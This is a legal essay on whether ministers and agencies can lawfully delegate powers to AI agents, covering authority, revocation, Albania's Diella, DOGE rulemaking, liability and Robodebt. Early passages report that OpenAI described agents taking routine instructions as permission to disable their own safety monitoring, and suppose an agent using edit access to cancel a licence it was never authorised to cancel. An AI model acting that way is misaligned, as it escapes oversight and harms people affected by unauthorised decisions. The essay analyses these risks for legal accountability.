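Whichever theory a department relies on, it has to know what the agent was allowed to do. A human official's limits are mostly in documents and the habits of the office. An agent has written instructions, but these can easily differ from its technical permissions, which determine what records it can open and change. The department might let its licensing agent edit the register of operators to correct addresses. The same permission may let the agent mark a licence as cancelled, although nobody authorised it to cancel anything.

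*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access from legal authority in business as well as government. Current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and that a system gave it access, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. A court should therefore not accept an access log as proof that the minister authorised a cancellation.

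Instructions are also open to interpretation. The American Law Institute defines an agent's actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, based on what the principal has said or done. This lets a human assistant fill small gaps sensibly. When the agent is software, it is hard to know whose reasonable belief counts, and the system may fill gaps in ways that no sensible assistant would. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). A department would do better to list the powers an agent may use, and state that it may use no others, than to rely on the agent's understanding of a general instruction.

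AI agents can also give work to other agents. The licensing agent might start one agent to search court records, another to assess the owner's letter and a third to draft the notice. The Restatement lets an agent appoint a subagent only if the principal authorises it, and makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's actions. Public law has a similar presumption against sub-delegation. Neither rule is easy to apply to software. If the department runs all four agents as one system, a court might reasonably treat them as parts of a single machine. The Restatement's rule about responsibility would then make no difference, since the department would be responsible for the whole system anyway.

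The position changes when one of the agents belongs to another public body. Suppose the licensing agent asks the tax authority's agent whether the owner is honest, and treats the answer as final. A department may lawfully gather facts from outside, but here the tax authority's system would have decided whether the owner was fit, just as the Minister of Agriculture in effect decided the appeal in *Lavender*. This could happen in seconds, without anyone in either department having chosen it. Blycha and colleagues also ask who resolves a conflict between agents in the same organisation. If one agent renews a licence and another cancels it on the same morning, the department needs a rule about which act counts. Among officials, the hierarchy usually settles such conflicts, but somebody would have to design one for the agents.

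### Updates, revocation and later approval

An authorisation for an official normally names a person or a post. For an agent, the department has to decide whether it is authorising a product, a particular version or whichever version the supplier is currently running. An update can change how the agent interprets the word "unfit" in thousands of cases at once. Officials also change their interpretations without being authorised again, but they seldom all make the same change overnight.

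If the department relies on the tool theory, an update is a problem because the minister is supposed to have decided by setting up the agent, and the supplier has now changed that setup. If it relies on the Carltona principle, the new version resembles a new official whose suitability the department has not assessed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American law should specify when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule the system applies, in which case the agency would have to go through a new legal process. It also proposes that agencies keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. British law has no general rule of this kind, but a department that could not say which version had cancelled the coach licence would struggle to prove that the version was suitable.

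Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. The rule protects a human agent who keeps working in good faith, but it makes little sense for software. If the minister withdraws the agent's authority at noon, and a copy that has not received the message cancels a licence at 12:05, there is no good faith to protect. The authorising document could provide that revocation takes effect immediately, and the department could cut off the agent's access at the same moment. The department would also have to stop any other agents that the first one had set to work.

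In private law, people can also rely on apparent authority. If a principal leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone is authorised, the principal may be bound even after the authority has ended. A public body generally cannot gain a power this way, because officials could then enlarge their powers by acting as if they had them. If the authority ended at noon, a licence renewal that an operator receives at five past twelve could therefore be invalid, even though it looks the same as one sent that morning.

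Finally, the minister might try to approve the cancellation afterwards. A private principal can often adopt an unauthorised act and make it binding from the start. *Barnard* suggests that this would not work here, since the dock board could not rescue its port manager's suspensions by approving them later. The minister could instead consider the file and make a new decision, which would take effect from its own date. The owner would have kept his licence until then, and might have a complaint about the weeks when his coaches stood idle. The minister would also have to consider the case properly. If the agent had cancelled 400 licences and the minister approved all the cancellations in an afternoon from a list of names, the owners could argue that the minister had still not made a real decision.

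### A president's preferences in software

All this assumes that an office holder needs a legal way to hand work to an agent. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that AI could also extend the American president's control over work that other people already do. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture he gave in October 2025, begins with the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all federal executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. The theory has gained ground in the Supreme Court. In June 2026, as Caputo recounts, *Trump v Slaughter* overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

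Rozenshtein argues that the main obstacle to presidential control of the executive branch has always been practical, not legal. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and most of their decisions never reach the White House. AI could remove this obstacle. Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and staff throughout the government would have to submit their memos and proposals to it for review. The model could produce a presidential view on a wetlands permit or a rule about organic labels, even if the president had never thought about either. Aides would periodically show the president a sample of its answers and correct the model.

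He intends this as a warning. He argues that the slowness and independence of the civil service may help protect people from tyranny, and that perfect presidential control would be "a recipe for autocracy". In the lecture he also said that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used a language model to classify federal employees' replies to an email. He was more cautious in a later conversation, saying he did not know how far the team had got.

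Jack Goldsmith, who held that conversation with Rozenshtein, doubted that a model could learn preferences as changeable as Trump's. His example in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is an American attack on a boat near Venezuela. Trump said afterwards that he would not have wanted the second strike, and Goldsmith questioned whether a model would have known that beforehand. Rozenshtein conceded that AI would be least useful in such prominent cases, where the people around the president already try to work out what he wants. He thought it would make more difference to the many obscure decisions that no political appointee is watching, and that a model would only have to follow the president's wishes more closely than the present bureaucracy does.

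Goldsmith also objected that presidents learn from argument among their departments, which may bring up facts they did not know. A model trained on what a president has already said would not capture this. Rozenshtein answered that whether governments need such deliberation is an empirical question. He then fell back on the more modest claim that even a ten per cent increase in the president's control would matter a great deal. That seems much easier to defend than the idea of the whole government acting on a single will.

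In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong, and that the greater change would come from a model inside the Oval Office that gathers information from below and advises the president directly. This use also has legal limits, since the Supreme Court and the Office of Legal Counsel both accept that a president cannot delegate certain acts. DiNapoli asks whether the Constitution also requires the president to exercise independent judgment, which a president who always deferred to a model might have given up.

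He also asks whether AI agents that replaced members of the Cabinet would be "Officers of the United States", whom the government must appoint in ways the Constitution specifies. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) applies this requirement to "individuals" who hold a continuing federal position and exercise significant authority. Software is not an individual, so the test does not fit it. Gelblum argues in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices* that people who act merely as agents of a properly appointed officer are not officers themselves. To extend this argument to an AI system that works for a Senate-confirmed secretary, an administration would first have to explain how the system could be an agent at all, since under the Restatement it cannot be one.

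Rozenshtein's scenario has a legal weakness however good the model is, because a forecast of what a president would want is not a presidential decision. Under *Rosemond v Hudgins*, even a president's own statement that he intends to commute a sentence does not commute it, and a model's prediction of his intention is weaker evidence still. The president could not fix this by delegating to the model, because section 301 allows delegation only to senior officials. An agency head who follows the model lets software dictate the decision, without even a real presidential instruction to point to.

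The weakness matters most for decisions about individuals. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that, by volume, perhaps 99 per cent of the executive branch's work is deciding cases such as social security claims, and that a president might want to automate these decisions to control them. But the president's preferences have no bearing on whether a particular claimant is too disabled to work. *Morgan* requires whoever decides a case after a hearing to consider the evidence. An official who adjusted the result to suit the model would be relying on something the statute makes irrelevant.

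These rules help only if someone discovers violations. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that much of what Congress and the public learn about abuses comes from employees who leak or complain. Employees can also refuse an unlawful order, and may fear prosecution under a later president if they obey. By default, an AI system would do none of this, because its developers would build it to obey and keep secrets. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether developers could design government systems to report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders.

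Their concern also applies to the coach licence. British judges have called an official the minister's "alter ego", but the phrase describes the legal effect of the official's decision, not a duty to think like the minister. If an official knew that the minister disliked the coach owner, perhaps because the owner had paid for posters against the minister at the last election, the official would have to ignore that dislike. A model trained to predict what the minister would do might give it a lot of weight.

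## Governments that have given AI a title or a role in deciding

A few governments have announced that an AI system holds a high public post. The best known of these systems is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as a minister in his new cabinet. According to Dawn, he said he would entrust Diella with all decisions on public tenders, making them "100 per cent corruption-free".

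Corruption in public contracts is a major obstacle to Albania's joining the European Union. Rama argued that Diella was immune to corruption because it needs no pay and "has no cousins" (Arab News, *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, 2025). Coglianese and Lehr made the similar point that algorithms in general have no interests of their own. But the people who run the system and supply its data may well have such interests. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a special court imposed measures including house arrest on senior officials of the agency that oversees Diella, as prosecutors investigated alleged corruption, reportedly in the agency's own tenders.

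Diella had begun in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Anila Bisha, the actor who supplied its face and voice, is suing the government, saying her contract covered only their use in that chatbot.

### What the decrees gave the prime minister

The legal documents did much less than the announcement suggested. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister by decree on 12 September and the other members of the government by a second decree on 15 September. Each decree contained a provision about the virtual minister, which Arab News translates as giving Rama "responsibility for the creation and operation" of a virtual ministry of artificial intelligence called Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that the list of 16 cabinet members did not include Diella. Albanian Times' *President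 signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the decrees as creating a ministry led by an AI minister, but the decrees named only Rama as responsible for anything.

When Rama presented his programme to parliament on 18 September, he gave part of his speaking time to a video of Diella, explaining that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. In the video the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Dawn noted that nobody outside the government knew who or what had written the speech.

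The main constitutional objection is that a minister must be a human being. DW reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires this of every member of the Council of Ministers, because members deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitutional meaning of "minister" is "inseparable from a physical person". This objection is strong against what Rama announced but weaker against the decrees, because they did not give Diella a seat or a vote.

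### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the two provisions. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or any law, bypassing the safeguards for appointing a minister.

The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the court considered three powers that might have allowed it to review the decrees. The court can review acts that lay down general rules, but it found that these provisions affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures. It can settle disputes between state bodies about their powers, but the 39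 members were not a party to any such dispute and had not suffered directly from one. It can also decide whether somebody is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found no actual office holder whose eligibility it could examine.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, which the government uses as a tool to process procurement data. The court said it was not a ministry either, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

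Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that the opposition lost its case, and the decrees remain in force. The opposition lost largely because the judges agreed with it that Diella was not a minister, which meant there was no appointment to overturn. The government can therefore keep using the title, since the court has nothing to review if the title has no legal effect.

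The court said that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, although it did not have to decide whether an AI system could lawfully award a contract. If the government ever let the system choose the winner by itself, a losing bidder would quote the court's statement about public powers.

### What Diella has decided

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tenders. DW found none in October 2025, and Shehu reported the following February that it was still a chatbot. Rama said at a 2026 press conference, published by the Albanian Government, that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI procurement system and that the World Bank had not objected to them. The government was then "ready to move into the phase of building" the system Diella was supposed to run, though Diella had already been called a minister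 for months.

Diella is meant to collect companies' documents from more than 40 digital public registers, so that bidders no longer have to gather them and officials can no longer tamper with them. The system would also do much of the work of drafting specifications, calculating a contract's maximum price and evaluating the bids. Anyone with a complaint could check the whole process by hand from the start.

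Rama has withdrawn the promise that the AI would make all the decisions. In an undated speech on the Albanian Government's website, he said that "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission", using the information Diella provides. On 17 November 2026 he repeated that people would make the decisions and announced a second avatar, Gjoni, to handle some procurement work, as Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin që do të ketë* reports. Diella appeared by video at the same event to present a new model of central purchasing, and 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* still called it a minister.

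Even a human minister in Diella's place would have had little power over tenders. Rama said at the press conference that the government has moved the work of running tenders from ministries to a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator. Procurement officials therefore have the legal power to choose a winner, and under the present plan they will approve each result.

The value of that approval will depend on what the commission sees. If the system has already checked the documents, scored the bids and ranked them, a commission with little time may simply sign. A manual check would help a bidder who suspects an error and can afford to pursue it, but only after the commission had chosen.

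### An adviser in the Emirates and a director in Kazakhstan

The United Arab Emirates announced a more limited role for AI. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said on social media that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. An adviser needs no statutory power, so the government could do this without changing who holds such power. The system analyses proposals and gives technical advice, but the ministers still decide. The familiar legal risk is that ministers might stop exercising their own judgment.

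Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board. The vote would give SKAI a share in making decisions, which neither Diella nor the Emirati system has. The fund manages the state's stakes in large companies, so its directors make commercial decisions about public property rather than exercise powers over citizens.

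The legal force of SKAI's vote is doubtful. Kazakhstan's general statute on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director, and a company cannot waive that rule by announcement. Unless special legislation for the fund provides otherwise, the safest view is that the human directors hold the power and SKAI gives them an opinion in the form of a vote. This would make no practical difference if the human directors agreed, but if they were evenly split and SKAI's vote settled the matter, anyone who disliked the result would have a good reason to challenge it.

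### Drafting rules in American agencies

AI systems without titles may have more influence on what governments do. American agencies make many of the country's detailed rules on subjects such as vehicle safety and air pollution. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to comment, considers the comments and explains its final choice. A court can set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

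Senior officials at the Department of Transportation plan to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds", according to reporting cited in Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. The Environmental Protection Agency has announced a more limited use, in which AI sorts public comments into categories under human supervision. Contractors used to do this sorting by photocopying comments, cutting them up and putting them in piles, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled (GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

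Neither use gives the software any legal power. Congress gives most of the power to make transport rules to the Secretary of Transportation, and a draft binds nobody until an authorised official issues it. Secretaries have always relied on staff to write drafts. If officials have decided that a lorry's brakes must stop it within a certain distance, it matters little in law whether a lawyer or a language model writes the sentence. The model's involvement matters much more if officials ask it which safety rules to repeal and then adopt its list.

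The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) proposed something close to the second arrangement in 2025. It wanted to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. At that rate, the time allowed for 10,000 comments would be 100 seconds, enough for a person to read only a few of them.

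Ascher and Lewis, who work for the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue that officials who merely approved such output would break the 1946 Act in several ways. The Act requires an agency to consider the material before it, and courts expect the agency's explanation to reflect its actual reasoning. Agencies that use mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and defend their methods, so they should also have to explain why they trusted a language model. A federal appeals court has also warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. An AI summary that left out the main objections could have the same defect.

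The argument about mathematical models seems the most useful to a challenger, because it requires the agency to put its explanation on the public record. The argument about summaries is less certain because the limits of that rule are unclear, as Ascher and Lewis admit. They also concede that agencies may never use AI so crudely. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using the tools.

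In another DOGE project, in 2025, staff asked ChatGPT whether individual grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity, equity and inclusion, a category the administration wanted to eliminate. GovExec reports that they told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, and that the practice came to light through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. ChatGPT had no power to cancel grants, but if an official ended one solely because of its answer, that answer came close to being the decision, and the official contributed little beyond the formal act. The grant holder would also have an explanation of only about 20 words.

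### Agents that carry out the task

In these American examples, people act on the AI's output, but agents are now taking some actions themselves. MeriTalk's *With Agentic AI, Agencies Ask, ‘Can It, Should It, May It?’* (2026) reported in August that agents were taking on more operational tasks in government, and that officials wanted controls that matched an agent's autonomy to the risk and kept people accountable. "Operational tasks" could mean anything from booking a meeting, which requires permission to use the calendar, to closing a benefit claim, which uses a statutory power that belongs to somebody else.

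In September 2025, Ukraine's digital ministry opened a public trial of Diia.AI, an AI agent on the government's services portal that can complete a public service. A citizen could ask for an income certificate in a chat, and the system would request the information and deliver the certificate. The certificate reports what the tax authorities' records show. Issuing it requires no judgment, so no official needs to approve each one.

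That makes the Ukrainian service fairly easy to defend in law, even though it acts with less human involvement than Albania plans for Diella. Someone can be refused a loan because of a wrong certificate, but anybody can compare the certificate with the tax record and correct it. Choosing among five bids to build a road is different, because two honest officials might disagree about how much a builder's experience should count against a lower price. Albania's government has given Diella the title of minister but has so far kept that choice for people, with the software to advise them.

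## Who answers when an AI system exercises the power

If a transport department's AI agent wrongly cancels a coach operator's licence, the owner may want an explanation, his licence back, money for the weeks his coaches stood idle, and some consequence for whoever was at fault. In Britain, the minister explains the mistake to Parliament, the office holder defends the decision in court, the state pays any compensation, and individual officials face discipline or prosecution. The agent cannot bear any of these responsibilities. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from the premise that AI has no legal personality.

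A minister can explain a mistaken decision, and a court can quash it, even if nobody was at fault. Damages usually depend on fault, and punishment almost always does, so both are much harder to obtain when no official made the decision.

### Explaining the mistake to Parliament

British ministers have long had to account to Parliament for decisions they knew nothing about. The home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, explained this convention to the House of Commons in 1954, after officials had mishandled the disposal of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. He said ministers had to defend officials who had followed orders or policy. If an official had behaved badly without the minister's knowledge, the minister did not have to defend the conduct but still had to tell Parliament what had happened. An AI agent fits this convention fairly easily, since a minister can report an agent's mistake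 as well as one by an official she has never met.

An office holder can account for a mistake without resigning over it. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise teachers' estimates of A-level grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the estimates, and the government abandoned the results within days. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The head of Ofqual stepped down and the government removed the education ministry's top civil servant, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept his job for another year.

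Williamson had asked Ofqual to keep grades roughly in line with earlier years, and the algorithm did that by following rules that people had written. Members of Parliament (MPs) could establish this from the documents, which showed that Johnson was wrong to say the algorithm had mutated. A minister could make the same excuse more plausibly about an AI agent that had chosen its own steps, and MPs would need technical help to test it.

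### Defending the decision in court

The owner's claim for judicial review would be against the minister as an office holder, so it would not lapse if the minister resigned. The House of Lords drew this distinction between office and person in *M v Home Office* (1993). In 1991 the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, had disobeyed a judge's order to bring back an asylum seeker whom the Home Office had deported to Zaire. The Lords upheld a finding of contempt of court, but against the office of home secretary rather than Baker personally.

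Court review can work without a human decision-maker. If the law attributes the cancellation to the minister, the court reviews it as the minister's decision. Otherwise, the court can quash it because nobody with the power to cancel made the decision.

It is harder to give evidence of how the agent reached its decision. A department normally meets its duty of candour with a statement by an official who was involved, but no official could swear to why the agent disbelieved the owner. That may help the owner, since a department that cannot explain a decision may lose. But he has to bring a claim first, promptly and within three months at most. If the agent made the same error about 400 operators, many of them would probably never sue.

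### Paying for the damage

Even if the court quashes the cancellation, it will not usually order compensation for the owner. English law does not award damages merely because a public body acted unlawfully, so the owner would need a separate claim, most obviously in negligence.

*Trent Strategic Health Authority v Jain* (2009) suggests that he would struggle. A health authority persuaded a magistrate to cancel a nursing home's registration without telling the owners first. A tribunal later found for the owners, but by then the residents had gone and the business was ruined. The House of Lords sympathised, but held that the authority had owed the owners no duty of care because its power existed to protect the residents. The coach owner would face the same objection whether an AI system or a human official had cancelled his licence, because the minister licenses operators to protect passengers.

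An AI agent adds another obstacle because software cannot be sued. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, central government is liable for wrongs committed by its "servants or agents" only where the claimant could have sued the servant or agent personally. The claimant would therefore have to find an official who was negligent in choosing, instructing or supervising the software.

Blycha and colleagues think the department should not be able to defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about, and published incidents have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. On that argument, an agent's unpredictability is a risk that a responsible official has to guard against.

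A claim under the Human Rights Act 1998 is against the public authority itself, so the owner would not have to identify a careless official. He could argue that his licence was a possession and that the department had interfered with it unlawfully. However, courts award damages under the Act only where necessary to give "just satisfaction", and the sums are often modest.

French administrative law is better suited to the problem. Its courts have long compensated people for a "fault of the service". A claimant has to show that the public service worked badly, but does not have to identify the official responsible.

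In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 makes the federal government liable for its employees' negligence. It does not cover contractors, and it exempts discretionary policy choices, which might well include the choice to use an AI system. Claimants in Michigan relied on the state constitution instead. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used the MiDAS computer system to accuse people of fraud. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided by itself and found that 93% were wrong. In *Bauserman* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let victims claim damages from the agency for taking their money without due process. The state settled for $20 million.

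### Misfeasance in public office

English and Australian law have one civil wrong specifically for the abuse of public power, called misfeasance in public office. The leading English case is *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000), brought by depositors who lost money when the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed. They alleged that Bank of England officials had licensed and supervised BCCI in bad faith.

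The House of Lords held that a claimant can prove misfeasance by showing that the official used the power intending to injure somebody. A claimant can also prove it by showing that the official knew the act was unlawful and would probably cause injury, or was recklessly indifferent to both possibilities. Even gross incompetence is not enough. The depositors won the right to a trial but abandoned their claim in 2005, after years of litigation.

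An AI agent has no state of mind that a court would recognise, so a misfeasance claim would fail at the start if the official who set the agent up sincerely believed that it was lawful and accurate. The claim becomes much stronger if somebody learns of the problem. Suppose a manager reads in March that the agent is cancelling licences on a ground the Act does not allow, and leaves it running until the end of the financial year. The manager has now made their own decision, knowing that it is unlawful and will hurt people. Government can be liable for an employee's misfeasance as well as the employee, so the owner would not have to rely on the manager's ability to pay damages.

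### Misconduct as a crime

Misconduct in public office is also a crime, created by English judges centuries ago. An official commits it by wilfully neglecting a duty or misbehaving, without reasonable excuse, so badly as to abuse the public's trust. Someone who merely trusted a faulty system is very unlikely to have committed it.

The government is replacing this offence through the Public Office (Accountability) Bill. The bill is popularly known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football supporters died. The police covered up their own mistakes afterwards. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reported that the House of Commons had passed the bill unanimously on 14 July and that the House of Lords would approve it within weeks. But UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability)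 Bill* page showed it still in the Lords on 26 November. ExecProsec's petition, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the date of the next vote.

UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the Bill as it reached the Lords in July. Under clause 13, an office holder who uses the office to gain a benefit or cause a detriment commits an offence if they know, or ought to know, that the act is seriously improper. The maximum sentence is ten years. "Ought to know" is an objective test, so an official could not avoid liability just because they never considered whether the act was improper. But a reasonable person must also consider the act seriously improper, and according to the notes, the offence does not cover routine decisions that fall short of this.

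Using a bad AI system would seldom meet that description, but hiding its faults might. Protecting a reputation counts as a benefit under the notes, and "using" an office includes failing to use a power. An official who could have switched the agent off but kept it running to spare the department embarrassment would therefore be at some risk.

Clause 14 punishes office holders who intentionally or recklessly breach a duty to prevent death or serious injury, with up to 14 years in prison. It is meant for people whose jobs include protecting others from such harm, such as police officers and firefighters, and would rarely apply to someone running a licensing system. Clause 12 makes it an offence for a public authority or official to mislead the public, intentionally or recklessly, in a seriously improper way. The offence requires significant or repeated dishonesty, and the maximum sentence is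 two years. Falsely stating that an official had reviewed every AI decision could qualify if it harmed people, but an honest mistake about a system's accuracy would not.

The Bill also requires public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries, and can extend this duty to private companies that perform public functions. For the purposes of this duty, the Bill reverses the usual attribution by treating what a department did as the department's own act, even if the law otherwise regards it as the act of a particular office holder. A department could not avoid the duty by pointing out that the decision was legally the minister's.

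### Robodebt

Australians have used nearly all of these routes against Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme that recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. Many people's benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers were annual. The Department of Human Services compared these figures with the earnings people had declared and asked them to explain any difference, sometimes several years later. If someone did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

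Suppose a student claimed benefits from July to December, when she earned nothing, and then earned A$26,000 from January to June. Her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights of the tax year. The calculation would show an overpayment for the whole time she was claiming, although she had declared everything correctly.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such differences a year. At its height, the scheme generated about 20,000 letters a week. According to the Federal Court, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

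The scheme was unlawful because a person owed a debt only if they had received more than they were entitled to, and an annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt, brought a case that settled the point in November 2019. The government conceded, and the Federal Court declared that the department had no material that could show she owed the money. The government promised refunds in 2020.

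Tribunal members had been reaching the same conclusion since 2017. The department did not appeal, so no higher ruling forced it to stop, and it went on averaging. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) says the government "gamed" the tribunal system this way. Tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the debts. Officials in Sweden's student welfare programme, by contrast, explained differences in yearly income to students and let them correct wrong information immediately.

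A class action produced A$112 million in compensation in 2021. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement, he called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" that should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister. But he was not persuaded that they had actually known it was unlawful.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then obtained documents that the claimants had not seen. Its July 2023 report described how government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Early in 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet indicated that it would not. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that Morrison had failed to ask why the advice had changed and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled.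 She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had known that the proposal was misleading and kept silent. Morrison, by then a former prime minister, rejected the finding against him. Campbell had told the commission that her silence was an oversight.

Holmes thought elements of misfeasance appeared to be present, which gave the claimants grounds to reopen their settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Murphy and Holmes reached different views largely because they had different evidence. Claimants who must prove what officials knew may need a public inquiry to find out.

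Individuals have faced fewer consequences. Holmes referred some people to other authorities in a sealed chapter. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. It named Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon, but could not punish people who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the commission decided to investigate the six.

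The central fault of Australia's Robodebt scheme, often cited as proof of the danger of leaving government decisions to machines, was that the debts had no legal basis. A caseworker using the same method would have produced the same unlawful result, and staff did apply income averaging by hand in the pilot. Australia's social security legislation had a clause that treated a computer's decisions as those of the departmental secretary. The clause could make the secretary responsible for a demand, but it could not give the debt a legal basis.

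The case therefore does not settle whether an office holder can leave a decision to software, and the software was not AI. But it shows how automation can spread an error. Staff could not have pursued so many people so quickly, and some might have asked for better evidence before demanding money. Automation also let the department shift the work of finding that evidence to the people it accused.

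### Suppliers and their contracts

A private company usually builds the system that a department uses. The department can try to recover its losses from the company, but what it can claim depends mostly on their contract. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that contracts will probably be the main way of allocating liability for AI, and that negligence will matter mostly where no contract settles the question. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce's statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted some of its earlier statements.

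A supplier's standard terms might cap its liability at a year's fees and require the customer to check every output. Courts can refuse to enforce such terms if they are unreasonable. In the 1990s, St Albans council lost about £1.3 million because it set a local tax too low. It had relied on software from International Computers Ltd that overstated how many people would pay the tax. The contract limited the company's liability to £100,000, but the courts held the limit unreasonable, partly because the company was large, well insured and in a much stronger bargaining position.

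The coach owner has no contract with the supplier, so he would have to sue it in negligence. If the supplier had adapted another company's general-purpose model, that company would be even harder to hold liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of such models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. The owner could still argue that the harm was foreseeable, since on Blycha and colleagues' reasoning much of the harm that agents cause is now foreseeable.

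A company that runs a program can be an agent in law, although the program itself cannot, and this gives claimants another way to bring claims against suppliers. In the American case *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a jobseeker pursue a discrimination claim on the basis that Workday, whose software screened applications, had acted as the employers' agent.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that powerful technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

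This criticism applies more clearly to a small council than to a large ministry, which can negotiate its terms and demand to inspect a system before buying it. Moving liability to suppliers would also help public finances more than it would help the owner, unless he could sue them himself. Even if a contract made the supplier pay for a mistake, the minister would still answer for the decision and have to defend the cancellation in court.

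### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict what it will do. If its behaviour depends on what it has learned in use, its makers and users may no longer control it enough for anyone to blame them fairly.

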